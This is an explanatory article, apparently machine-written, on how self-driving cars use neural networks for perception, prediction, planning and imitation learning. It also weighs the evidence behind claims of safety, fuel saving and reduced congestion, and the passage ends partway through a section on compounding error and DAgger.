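# Deep Learning in Self-Driving Cars, and the Evidence for Claims of Safety, Fuel Saving and Less Congestion

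## What is a self-driving car, and what has been promised for it?

A self-driving car is a car in which a computer does some or all of the driving. The computer uses sensors to find the road and the traffic around it, and it steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers have experimented with the idea for decades. Much of today's industry descends from a project Google began in 2009. That project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The software in these cars now relies heavily on deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote by hand.

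People use "self-driving car" to mean either a car that needs a driver's supervision or a taxi that has no driver. Tesla buyers can pay for a feature long sold as Full Self-Driving, but they must watch the road for the whole trip when using it. A passenger in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco can sit in the back and fall asleep. SAE International, the engineering body that sets the industry's vocabulary, advises against the term "self-driving" and classifies the products by what the human still has to do.

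### Who watches the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road and responds | Who copes when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
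| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when asked |
| 4 | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car has a supervised system, which can keep it in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead for hours, but the driver must watch for hazards, such as a child at the kerb, because the system cannot recognise or respond to every event. A Level 4 car is driverless, meaning that nobody in it has to do anything. If a computer fails, or the car reaches the edge of the conditions it was built for, it must bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping.

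The systems the public can buy, such as Tesla's, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 does not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

An SAE level describes the role that the manufacturer gives the human, not the quality of the software. No road test can reveal the level. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching a Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

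This is why a safety figure for a supervised system doesn't apply to a driverless taxi. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and that the drivers supervising it catch 99 of every 100 such mistakes. Together, the system and its drivers crash once every million miles. Without the drivers, and with nothing else changed, the same software would crash once every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often.

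Supervision can also have the opposite effect on the figure, because watching a machine that rarely errs is monotonous. IIHS warns of attention fatigue and of drivers who trust the technology too much, so some crashes may happen that an ordinary alert driver would have avoided. Drivers also choose when to switch on a Level 2 system, and they may well choose the easier miles. A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to catch its mistakes or decide when to use the system.

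Remote staff can advise a Waymo that meets a situation it cannot handle. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that he prefers "highly automated" to "autonomous" for this reason (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Under SAE's definitions, such advice does not lower the car's level of automation, because the car still does the driving.

### Where the car is meant to drive

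Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and hours. The domain can be very narrow: one of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a feature for slow freeway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

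A crash rate applies only to the domain in which it was measured. A car that drives only on dry suburban streets might have an excellent record, but that record wouldn't show how it handles snow. Domains also change, sometimes because of regulators. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone on November 5, and that a day later another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, but Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

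The episode shows that a domain is hard to define fully in advance. A company can draw the edge of a city on a map, but a construction closure can appear overnight on a road that was inside the domain the day before. SAE leaves it to the automated system to determine when such a change requires a stop. The car therefore has to recognise that its conditions have changed, using the same sensors and networks whose limits the domain was supposed to account for.

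### Sensors and training

Self-driving cars sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record colour and shape, which a car needs to read signs and traffic lights, but a single image gives distance only indirectly, and darkness or glare degrades it. Radar sends out radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. It works well in rain and fog but gives a coarse picture. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing each echo. Since the light travels out and back, the distance is the speed of light multiplied by the delay and divided by two, so an echo after 200 billionths of a second means an object is 30 metres away. Many thousands of these echoes form a three-dimensional map of points around the car. Waymo combines all three sensors, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

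These devices cannot recognize a pedestrian, so a neural network does that. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns the sensor readings into an output such as "pedestrian, probability 0.6". To train it, engineers collect examples for which they already have the right answer. They also choose a loss, a formula that gives a larger number for a worse output. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which is about 0.51 for a probability of 0.6 and about 0.11 for 0.9.

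The training program then works out, for each weight *w*, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss *L*, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over millions of examples and ends up with a set of weights that does well on situations like those in the examples. The weights may not do as well on unfamiliar situations, which is an important concern for a car.

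### Where the cars are in late 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis had reached 14 American cities according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), and 15 by mid-November according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). They give more than half a million rides a week. Riders had been able to use freeways only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Since California ordered Waymo to halt freeway rides, the public service has run only on surface streets, though Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Chinese companies, including Baidu, have also put driverless taxis on public roads.

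Owners can use supervised systems almost anywhere they drive, and in the United States these systems are a common feature of new cars. Europe has been slower to permit Tesla's version, but several countries did so in the autumn of 2026. *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists the countries, from Finland to Croatia, that allowed it by November 13. Italy followed about a week later, and Chen (2026), in *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*, expected a European Union vote before the end of the year. Germany's transport ministry supports approval but wants the product renamed. Tesla has offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" so that drivers understand they remain responsible, according to a ministry statement reported by Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

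### Three promises

When Sebastian Thrun announced Google's self-driving car project on the company's blog in October 2010, he made the three claims that have been repeated since. He said the cars would prevent crashes and might cut the world's road deaths by as much as half. He also said they would reduce carbon emissions, and that cars travelling close together in "highway trains" would use less energy and let major roads carry more people.

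Companies now emphasize the safety claim most. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and Tesla also makes safety claims for its supervised system.

The claim about saving fuel has changed now that some self-driving cars are electric. Waymo runs electric taxis and presents them as a way to cut emissions, but some of that reduction comes from the electric motor and would occur with a human driver too. Any energy saving from the automation itself has to be shown separately.

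The highway trains that were meant to ease congestion have not arrived. In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry agreed that Tesla's supervised system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Nedelea reported that the ministry conceded that small excesses can sometimes keep traffic moving smoothly. This is a much more modest claim than the promise that roads would carry more people.

### The 94% argument

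Before self-driving cars had a crash record, advocates cited a statistic about human error. The website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, based its case for automated vehicles on the statement that "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error". An NHTSA official, Jack Danielson, told Congress something similar in July 2017, according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). The statistic seems to imply that removing the human driver would prevent nearly all of these crashes.

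The number comes from NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which sent researchers to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007. Statisticians weighted a sample of 5,470 crashes to represent about 2,189,000 nationwide. For each crash, the researcher normally recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the collision imminent. This was often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a short summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, assigns the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the environment in 2%, with the remaining 2% unknown.

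Singh states in the same document that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as an assignment of fault. He also notes that researchers inspected the vehicles mostly from the outside, so they could have missed hidden mechanical faults.

Coding a crash by a single critical reason can leave out much of what caused it, as one case from the survey shows. A woman was driving a 1993 Toyota Camry downhill round a bend in the rain, near the speed limit. The car hit standing water about a quarter of an inch deep, spun across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. The rear tyres had no tread left, and the researcher coded the tyres as the critical reason, with speed too fast for the conditions and the wet road as associated factors. Mueller (2022) uses the case in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* to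 illustrate that crashes often have several contributing factors. The national totals count this crash among the 2% attributed to vehicles, although a slower driver might have kept the car on the road. Many of the 94% attributed to drivers must also have had other contributing factors, such as a badly designed junction or a worn brake, before the driver's final mistake.

Suppose, though, that the 94% really were crashes that humans caused. The conclusion still would not follow, because someone or something has to do the driving. Let *p* be the share of those crashes that an automated car would avoid, and *n* the new crashes it would cause, as a fraction of today's total. The crashes that remain are

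1 − 0.94*p* + *n*

The hopeful reading assumes that *p* is 1 and *n* is 0, which leaves 6% of today's crashes. If the car avoids half of the human-error crashes but its own errors add a tenth of today's total, 63% remain. The survey could not measure either quantity because it included no automated cars. It also counted only the occasions on which drivers failed, not the miles they drove without failing.

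In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy called the statistic misleading and asked the Transportation Department to stop using it, according to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents. NHTSA removed the statistic from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022).

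### How many crashes would better eyes prevent?

By then, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) at IIHS had gone back to the same survey. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* examines how many crashes would be prevented if cars saw better than people and were free of the effects of alcohol, illness and sleepiness, but otherwise drove much as people do.

The researchers reviewed the case files and recorded all the driver-related factors in each crash, rather than a single critical reason, under five headings. Sensing and perceiving covers distraction, blocked views and hazards noticed too late. Predicting covers misjudged gaps and wrong guesses about what another road user would do. Planning and deciding includes speeding, illegal manoeuvres and following too closely. Execution covers poor control of the car, such as a wrong swerve or an overcorrection,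 and incapacitation covers alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. The researchers then assumed that every vehicle on the road was automated, and removed the crashes that involved an incapacitated driver or had only sensing and perceiving factors.

That removed 33% of crashes: 23% for sensing alone and 10% for incapacitation. The other 67% could remain. Planning and deciding factors figured in 41% of all crashes, execution in 23% and predicting in 17%. (These add up to more than 67 because one crash can have several factors.)

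The study's estimate that a third of crashes would be prevented applies to one imagined kind of car, though newspapers reported it as the limit for self-driving cars in general. The estimate generously assumes that the sensors work perfectly, the systems never malfunction and the cars cause no new crashes. Other choices lower it. If a driver was both speeding and looking at a phone, the study counts the crash among the 67% that would remain, although a car that saw the hazard in time might well have stopped. The survey also covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so the 10% for incapacitation is probably too low, because drunk and drowsy drivers are likely to make up more of the traffic after midnight.

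An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, immediately objected that the study had wrongly limited what automated cars could prevent, according to Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. The objection is reasonable, because a computer need not speed, and speeding alone was a factor in 23% of the crashes. Jessica Cicchino, one of the three researchers, said that more crashes would be prevented if the cars obeyed all traffic laws, including speed limits, and that the number depends heavily on how companies program them, as TTNews' *Study* reported. IIHS later found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, which is consistent with her account because the study's estimate of a third was not an upper limit.

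The study's main warning was about the wishes of the people in the car. Much of what Mueller and colleagues classed as planning and deciding was deliberate. Drivers speed because they want to arrive sooner, and a company that sells cars has a reason to give them what they want. In its "Mad Max" setting, the American version of Tesla's supervised system drives far above the speed limit in some circumstances.

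## What do neural networks do inside the car?

A self-driving car's speed is the final result of a chain of calculations. In the traditional design, the chain has three separate parts. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts how they will move, and planning chooses the car's own path. The chain runs many times a second, each time on new sensor readings.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 27 mph, along a city street at dusk. A cyclist is riding ahead beside a row of parked cars, and a van further on has stopped partly in the cyclist's way. The cyclist may go straight through the narrow gap or swerve into the car's lane, and the software must decide now whether to slow down.

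### From camera images to a map

The planner needs positions in metres, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead and two metres to the right. Each pixel in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, because a small object nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one far away. The software therefore has to convert images from several cameras into one map of the ground as seen from above, which engineers call a bird's-eye view.

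Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, showed how a network could learn the conversion. Their network first computes a list of numbers, called features, for each pixel. Nobody chooses what the features stand for. Training settles that, and some of them may come to indicate the edge of a wheel or the texture of a road. The network also gives each pixel a set of probabilities over distances from 4 to 45 metres, in steps of one metre. It then places a copy of the features at every one of those distances, scaled by the probability:

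*c*(*d*) = *α*(*d*) × *c*

Here *c* is the pixel's list of features and *α*(*d*) is the probability that the thing in the pixel is *d* metres away. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a distance of 30 metres and 0.3 to 31 metres, the features are multiplied by 0.7 at the nearer point and by 0.3 at the farther one. When the distance is unclear, the features are spread along the whole line of sight.

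The program uses each camera's known position and direction to convert every pixel and distance into a spot on the ground. It lays a grid of 200 by 200 cells around the car, each half a metre across, and adds up the features that fall in each cell. A second network processes this grid much as it would a picture, and marks the cells that contain vehicles or road. In training, the program compares the finished map with a labelled one and adjusts the weights of both networks. This improves the distance probabilities even though no sensor supplies the true distances.

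Philion and Fidler scored the maps by overlap, which is the area that the predicted and real cars share, divided by the area that either covers. Their camera-based network scored 32% for cars, and a network that used a single lidar scan scored 40%. The gap was much wider at night.

If the distance is wrong, the cyclist ends up in the wrong cell, and prediction and planning start from a false position. *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for an explicit distance by reversing the procedure, starting from each cell on the ground and working back to the images. For each cell, it takes a column of points at several heights, calculates where they would appear in each camera's image, and combines the features around those places in a weighted sum. The network computes the weights separately for each cell, which is known as attention. BEVFormer also keeps the grid from the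 previous moment, shifts it to allow for the car's movement, and uses attention to draw on it. The previous grid helps it estimate speed, which a single image doesn't show, and detect objects that are now partly hidden, such as a cyclist passing behind a parked car.

These maps usually describe each object as a box, which is a poor description of a digger with its arm out. Boxes also depend on a list of known categories, which may not include a rubbish bin that has rolled into the road. An occupancy grid handles both problems by dividing the space around the car into small cubes. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) requires the network to label each cube free, occupied or unobserved, and to give each occupied cube a category, with "general object" for anything outside the known ones. The "unobserved" label is useful in the example because the space behind the van may not be empty,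 and someone could step out of it.

People cannot draw such labels by eye from photographs. Tian and colleagues built theirs from lidar by combining scans from many moments, filling the remaining holes, and tracing rays from the sensors to work out which cubes were visible. A network trained on these labels can drive with cameras alone, but its ability to judge distance comes from the lidar data.

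### Lidar points, boxes and tracks

Lidar avoids the hardest step because every echo already has a three-dimensional position. But the points are irregularly spaced and thin out with distance. The lidar used for Waymo's public research dataset produces about 180,000 points every tenth of a second, and most of the space around the car contains none. The software sorts the points into small cubes or tall columns, and a network summarises the points in each one. The result is again a grid seen from above.

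Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl (2020), in *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking*, described a simple way to find objects in that grid. For each kind of object, the network produces a heatmap, which is a value between 0 and 1 for every cell, and each peak marks the centre of an object. The training target is a map with a small smooth bump over each labelled object. Because nearly every cell is empty, a network could achieve a low average loss by putting out values near zero everywhere. The researchers therefore used a focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of cells that the network already gets right. For a cell that holds a centre, a common version is

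*L* = −(1 − *p*)² ln *p*

where *p* is the heatmap value. It comes to about 0.08 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.001 at *p* = 0.9, a ratio of nearly 80. With the plain logarithm the ratio is about 5.

At each peak the network also predicts the object's size, heading and velocity, and training penalises the difference between these predictions and the labelled values. Velocity makes tracking easy, because the program can move each newly detected object back by the distance it should have covered since the last frame, then pair it with the closest object it was already following. If no new detection matches an existing track, the program keeps that track for up to three frames before deleting it, so it doesn't lose a cyclist after one missed detection.

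Cars with both cameras and lidar have to merge the two kinds of data. Attaching camera features to lidar points wastes most of the features. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) calculated in *BEVFusion* that only about 5% of them match a point from a typical 32-beam lidar. They instead convert both sensors' data to overhead grids, stack the grids, and use another network to combine them and correct small misalignments.

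### What the cyclist might do next

The perception system reports a cyclist's position, speed and recent path, but other details can also help predict what the cyclist will do. In early systems, programmers decided what to record about each road user, perhaps its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. A cyclist who glances back over one shoulder is more likely to pull out, but a list that doesn't include head position misses that clue. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's software now learns in training what to record about each object. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the publication that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

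A forecast of a single path would mislead the planner. If engineers train a network to predict one path and penalise the squared distance from the actual path, its best prediction is the average of the possible paths. Suppose one cyclist in ten in this position swerves out by 1.5 metres and the others go straight. The average is a drift of 15 centimetres, which hardly any cyclist would follow and which gives the car no reason to slow down. The network should instead predict several paths, each with a probability, such as 0.9 for going straight and 0.1 for swerving.

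Training such a network calls for a loss that rewards good probabilities as well as good paths. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the likelihood of what the cyclist actually did:

*L* = −ln Σₖ *π*ₖ *f*ₖ(*y*)

Here *y* is the path the cyclist took, *π*ₖ is the probability the network gave to forecast *k*, and *f*ₖ(*y*) is a bell curve that is high when *y* is close to forecast *k* and low when it is far away. When the cyclist swerves, only the swerve forecast contributes much to the sum. If that forecast's path was accurate, its probability of 0.1 adds −ln 0.1, or 2.3, to the loss. If the network had given the swerve a probability of 0.001, it would have added 6.9.

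Researchers usually compare finished forecasters by other measures. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the forecast and the real position over *T* moments:

ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ‖

Here *ŷ*ₜ is the forecast position at moment *t* and *yₜ* is the real one. When there are several forecasts, researchers conventionally score only the closest. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no forecast ends near the road user's actual final position, where "near" often means within two metres.

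Both measures can hide the information the planner needs most. Neither uses the forecaster's probabilities, so a forecaster that gives the swerve a probability of 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.001. The miss rate can also count a case as a success when the forecaster never predicts the swerve, because the swerve here is 1.5 metres and the forecast would still land within two metres.

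### Choosing a path

The planner generates candidate paths for the car, gives each a cost and picks the cheapest. A simple cost function has one term for delay and discomfort and one for the risk of a collision:

*C*(*τ*) = *D*(*τ*) + *H* × Σₖ *π*ₖ *q*ₖ(*τ*)

For a candidate path *τ*, *D* is the penalty for lost time and hard braking, *H* is the penalty for hitting someone, *π*ₖ is the probability of forecast *k*, and *q*ₖ is the chance that the car hits the cyclist if that forecast comes true. Real planners add terms for staying in lane, obeying the law and much else.

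This example compares two candidate paths, using invented numbers. A collision has a penalty of 1,000. If the car keeps its speed and the cyclist swerves, the chance of a collision is 0.3 even with emergency braking. If the car slows now, that chance falls to 0.01, but the delay and braking add a penalty of 3. Neither path leads to a collision if the cyclist goes straight.

| Candidate | Cost if the cyclist goes straight (probability 0.9) | Cost if the cyclist swerves (probability 0.1) | Expected cost |
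|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 300 | 30 |
| Slow down | 3 | 13 | 4 |

The car slows, although the cyclist will most likely go straight. A planner that considered only the most probable forecast would compare 0 with 3 and keep its speed. With these numbers, slowing is the better choice whenever the probability of a swerve is above about 1%, so the car slows if the forecast is 10% but not if it is 0.1%. The chain runs again a fraction of a second later. Once the cyclist is past the van, the probability of a swerve drops and the car can speed up.

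The cost of a collision matters just as much. At 100 instead of 1,000, keeping speed would cost 3.0 and slowing 3.1, and the car would carry on. Engineers can set such values by hand, or they can fit them to what people do. Philion and Fidler tried the second method. They grouped recorded drives into 1,000 typical paths and trained a network to give every cell of the overhead map a cost, so that a path's cost is the sum over the cells it crosses. Each path then gets a probability:

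*P*(*τ*) = exp(−*C*(*τ*)) / Σ exp(−*C*(*τ*′))

where the sum runs over all 1,000 paths. Training raises the probability of the path closest to the one the human driver took. The human's choice was among the network's top five in 15.5% of cases, against 19.3% for a version with one lidar scan and 25.0% with ten. Many of the thousand paths are close to one another, so a wrong choice by this test was not necessarily bad driving.

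In current cars the parts are less separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features, and another that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A third, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Tesla uses a network that turns video into a path and learns by imitating good human drivers. In *Article 39*, its application for European approval, Tesla attributes the path to "a continuous probabilistic optimization" and argues that this doesn't fit regulations written for systems that follow fixed rules.

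### Cameras alone, or more sensors?

The companies disagree more sharply about what should go into the networks. Tesla's supervised system uses eight cameras. The company began removing radar from its American Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long objected to the cost of lidar. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its newest design.

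One argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said in a January 2026 speech that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it (New India Abroad, *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim*, 2026). Cameras also cost less than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that a taxi service for the whole American market would need millions of vehicles. Musk has gone further, arguing that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", since the car must decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree (Electrek, 2025). He gave this as the reason that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

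Waymo later carried passengers on freeways, until California's ban. The company argues that cameras alone fall short in rare events. In a talk that Electrek (2026) covered, Dolgov showed people climbing over a barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. The camera image was nearly useless in these scenes, but the lidar image was clear. He also showed a Waymo with a branch stuck to it that the wipers couldn't remove. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports the company's view that camera-only systems can make a lot of progress, but their safety stops improving well before it is far better than a human's.

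Dolgov chose the clips himself, and they come from Waymo, which has already paid for lidar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the data from those miles make it "clear" that cameras aren't enough. The data can't establish that by themselves, because they show how cars with cameras, lidar and radar perform, and Waymo has no comparable fleet of camera-only cars.

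Researchers can use public datasets to compare cameras and lidar on the same scenes. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, only lidar found another 22.4%, only the camera found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. The share that neither found rose from 5% within 10 metres to 58% beyond 50 metres. Traffic cones were the one listed category in which objects found only by the camera outnumbered those found only by lidar.

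These figures describe single moments, research software and a fairly coarse lidar, and they include distant and partly hidden objects, so they don't mean that a real car overlooks a third of what is around it. They may also understate how well cameras perform. An object counted as found only if the predicted box overlapped the real one enough, so a camera detector that placed a cone half a metre too far away would have been marked as missing it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that conventional error measures penalise camera detectors more than a measure built around safety does.

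Cameras have also been catching up. The table shows mean average precision on nuScenes, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. The first column shows the best single models in the 2022 comparison, and the second shows the best of the models used in the 2026 study.

| Sensors | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Cao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
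| Cameras | 41.7 | 55.0 |
| Lidar | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 72.1 |

The gap between cameras and lidar shrank from about 18 points to about 10, which gives some support to Elluswamy's view that better software can extract more from the same images. But the combination beat either sensor alone both times. The best available answer to Musk's question about which sensor to trust is therefore to use both, with a network that learns how far to rely on each one for a given place. Musk is right that the choice is difficult. Cao and colleagues warn that relying on the weaker sensor produces false alarms or missed objects, and that engineers cannot easily inspect how a network weighs the two. When Cao's team gave four existing networks an explicit map of where each sensor is reliable, the scores rose by up to 1.3 points.

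Lidar also has limits, since its points are sparse at long range and bad weather degrades them (*SARFusion*, 2026). Radar copes better with rain and fog, and adding it to cameras is a cheaper alternative to lidar. *Instance-Guided Radar Depth Estimation for 3D Object Detection* (2026) improved a camera system by using radar to guide its distance estimates. Lidar is getting cheaper too. Waymo (2026) says its newest design benefits from large cost reductions across the industry over five years, and that it needs fewer than half as many cameras as the previous one.

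Road incidents suggest that relying on cameras alone is risky, but the evidence is not conclusive. Reuters reported in May 2026 that NHTSA was investigating at least nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's supervised system failed in reduced visibility such as fog or sun glare. Nobody has shown how many of them lidar would have prevented. The case for a second kind of sensor is strong for driverless cars, though, because no human can take over when a camera is blocked or blinded by glare.

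### Detailed maps

Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map of every street they serve, which it prepares before opening a service. The software uses this record of the street as one more input. The map helps in poor visibility and at complicated junctions, and it leaves more of the car's computing capacity for processing whatever is new. Because streets change, the car still has to detect new closures itself, and Waymo has to keep its maps up to date.

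Musk has called Waymo's local approach "quite fragile". In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla's coming taxi service in Austin would be a "generalized AI solution" that did not need high-precision local maps. But Reuters reported, citing two employees with direct knowledge of the work, that for months before the June 2025 launch Tesla filmed a limited zone of the city to map its stop lights, road signs and other features. Staff then labelled the video so that the software could handle difficult situations there, such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. The labelling department in Utah doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. Tesla had prepared similarly for its robotaxi show at a film studio in October 2024, when staff spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings along the route.

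Reuters relied on unnamed former employees, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. Labelled video is also not quite equivalent to Waymo's map, since Reuters describes the video as material for training the software, while Waymo's cars consult their map as they drive. But the promise was that Tesla could expand quickly without slow local preparation, and in Austin it still did that preparation. Four of the former employees said this kind of work would be impossible on a broad scale. Nearly a year after the launch, Tesla had about 50 taxis in the city, some still with a safety monitor in the front seat.

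## How can one network learn to drive from examples?

Labelling video by hand, as Tesla's staff did for Austin, takes a lot of people. Recordings of human driving need much less hand labelling, because the car can log how the driver steered and braked at every moment, and those actions serve as the labels. Training a network to reproduce them is called imitation learning. In end-to-end driving, one network turns sensor data into a path or a steering command, and training adjusts the whole network together.

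### Early imitators

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. It followed a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, because collecting enough real ones would have been difficult, so it did not learn by imitating a human driver.

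The network often drove badly because the drawn roads differed from real ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore trained a later version to copy a person. Someone drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes while the network trained on the live camera image and the driver's steering. The network had fewer than 5,000 connections, yet it could then steer at 20 mph, the van's top speed, including on stretches of the road it had not trained on.

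Pomerleau saw that recordings of good drivers contain no examples of getting back to the middle of the road, because good drivers stay there. To create such examples, he used software to shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted image.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, revived the method with far more data in a system now known as PilotNet. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network with 250,000 weights on about 72 hours of driving. The loss was the average squared difference between the network's steering and the human's:

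*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*g*(*s*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ)²

Here *s*ᵢ is a camera image, *a*ᵢ is the driver's steering at that moment, *g*(*s*ᵢ) is the network's output and *N* is the number of images. The researchers expressed steering as one divided by the turning radius, which is zero when the car drives straight. They also used shifted images, some from two extra cameras mounted to the left and right, and labelled each one with the steering that would bring the car back to its lane position within two seconds. The network's early layers came to respond to the edges of the road, which nobody had labelled.

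On a typical drive in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulator, the driver had to take over about every five minutes.

### How small mistakes add up

Shifted images help with one case of a more general problem, which engineers call compounding error. The training examples come from situations the human driver got into, but once the network is driving, its own steering determines what the camera records next. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the right, the next image differs slightly from the recordings, which makes another error more likely. That error takes the car further from the situations in the training data.

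Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad it can get. Take a drive of *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations a human driver meets, the network differs from the human with probability *ε*. Its total cost can then exceed the human's by as much as

*T*²*ε*

The square comes from the time a car spends off course. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains it by supposing that the car never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at decision *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1), and it spoils that decision and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has 600 decisions. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, about 6% of these drives include a mistake. The first mistake comes halfway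 through on average and spoils about 300 decisions, so the average across all drives is about 18 bad decisions. If each mistake spoiled only one decision, the average would be 0.06. The formula gives a higher figure, 36, because it is an upper limit.

Ross and his co-authors proposed a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary imitation. Then the network drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation that the network got into. The program adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new network on everything, and repeats the cycle. The limit on the extra cost becomes, apart from a small constant,

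*uTε*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The table uses the same *ε* as before and assumes that the expert needs ten decisions, or one second, to put a mistake right.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Imitation alone, *T*²*ε* | Own mistakes corrected in training, *uTε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 36 | 0.6 |
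| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 144 | 1.2 |
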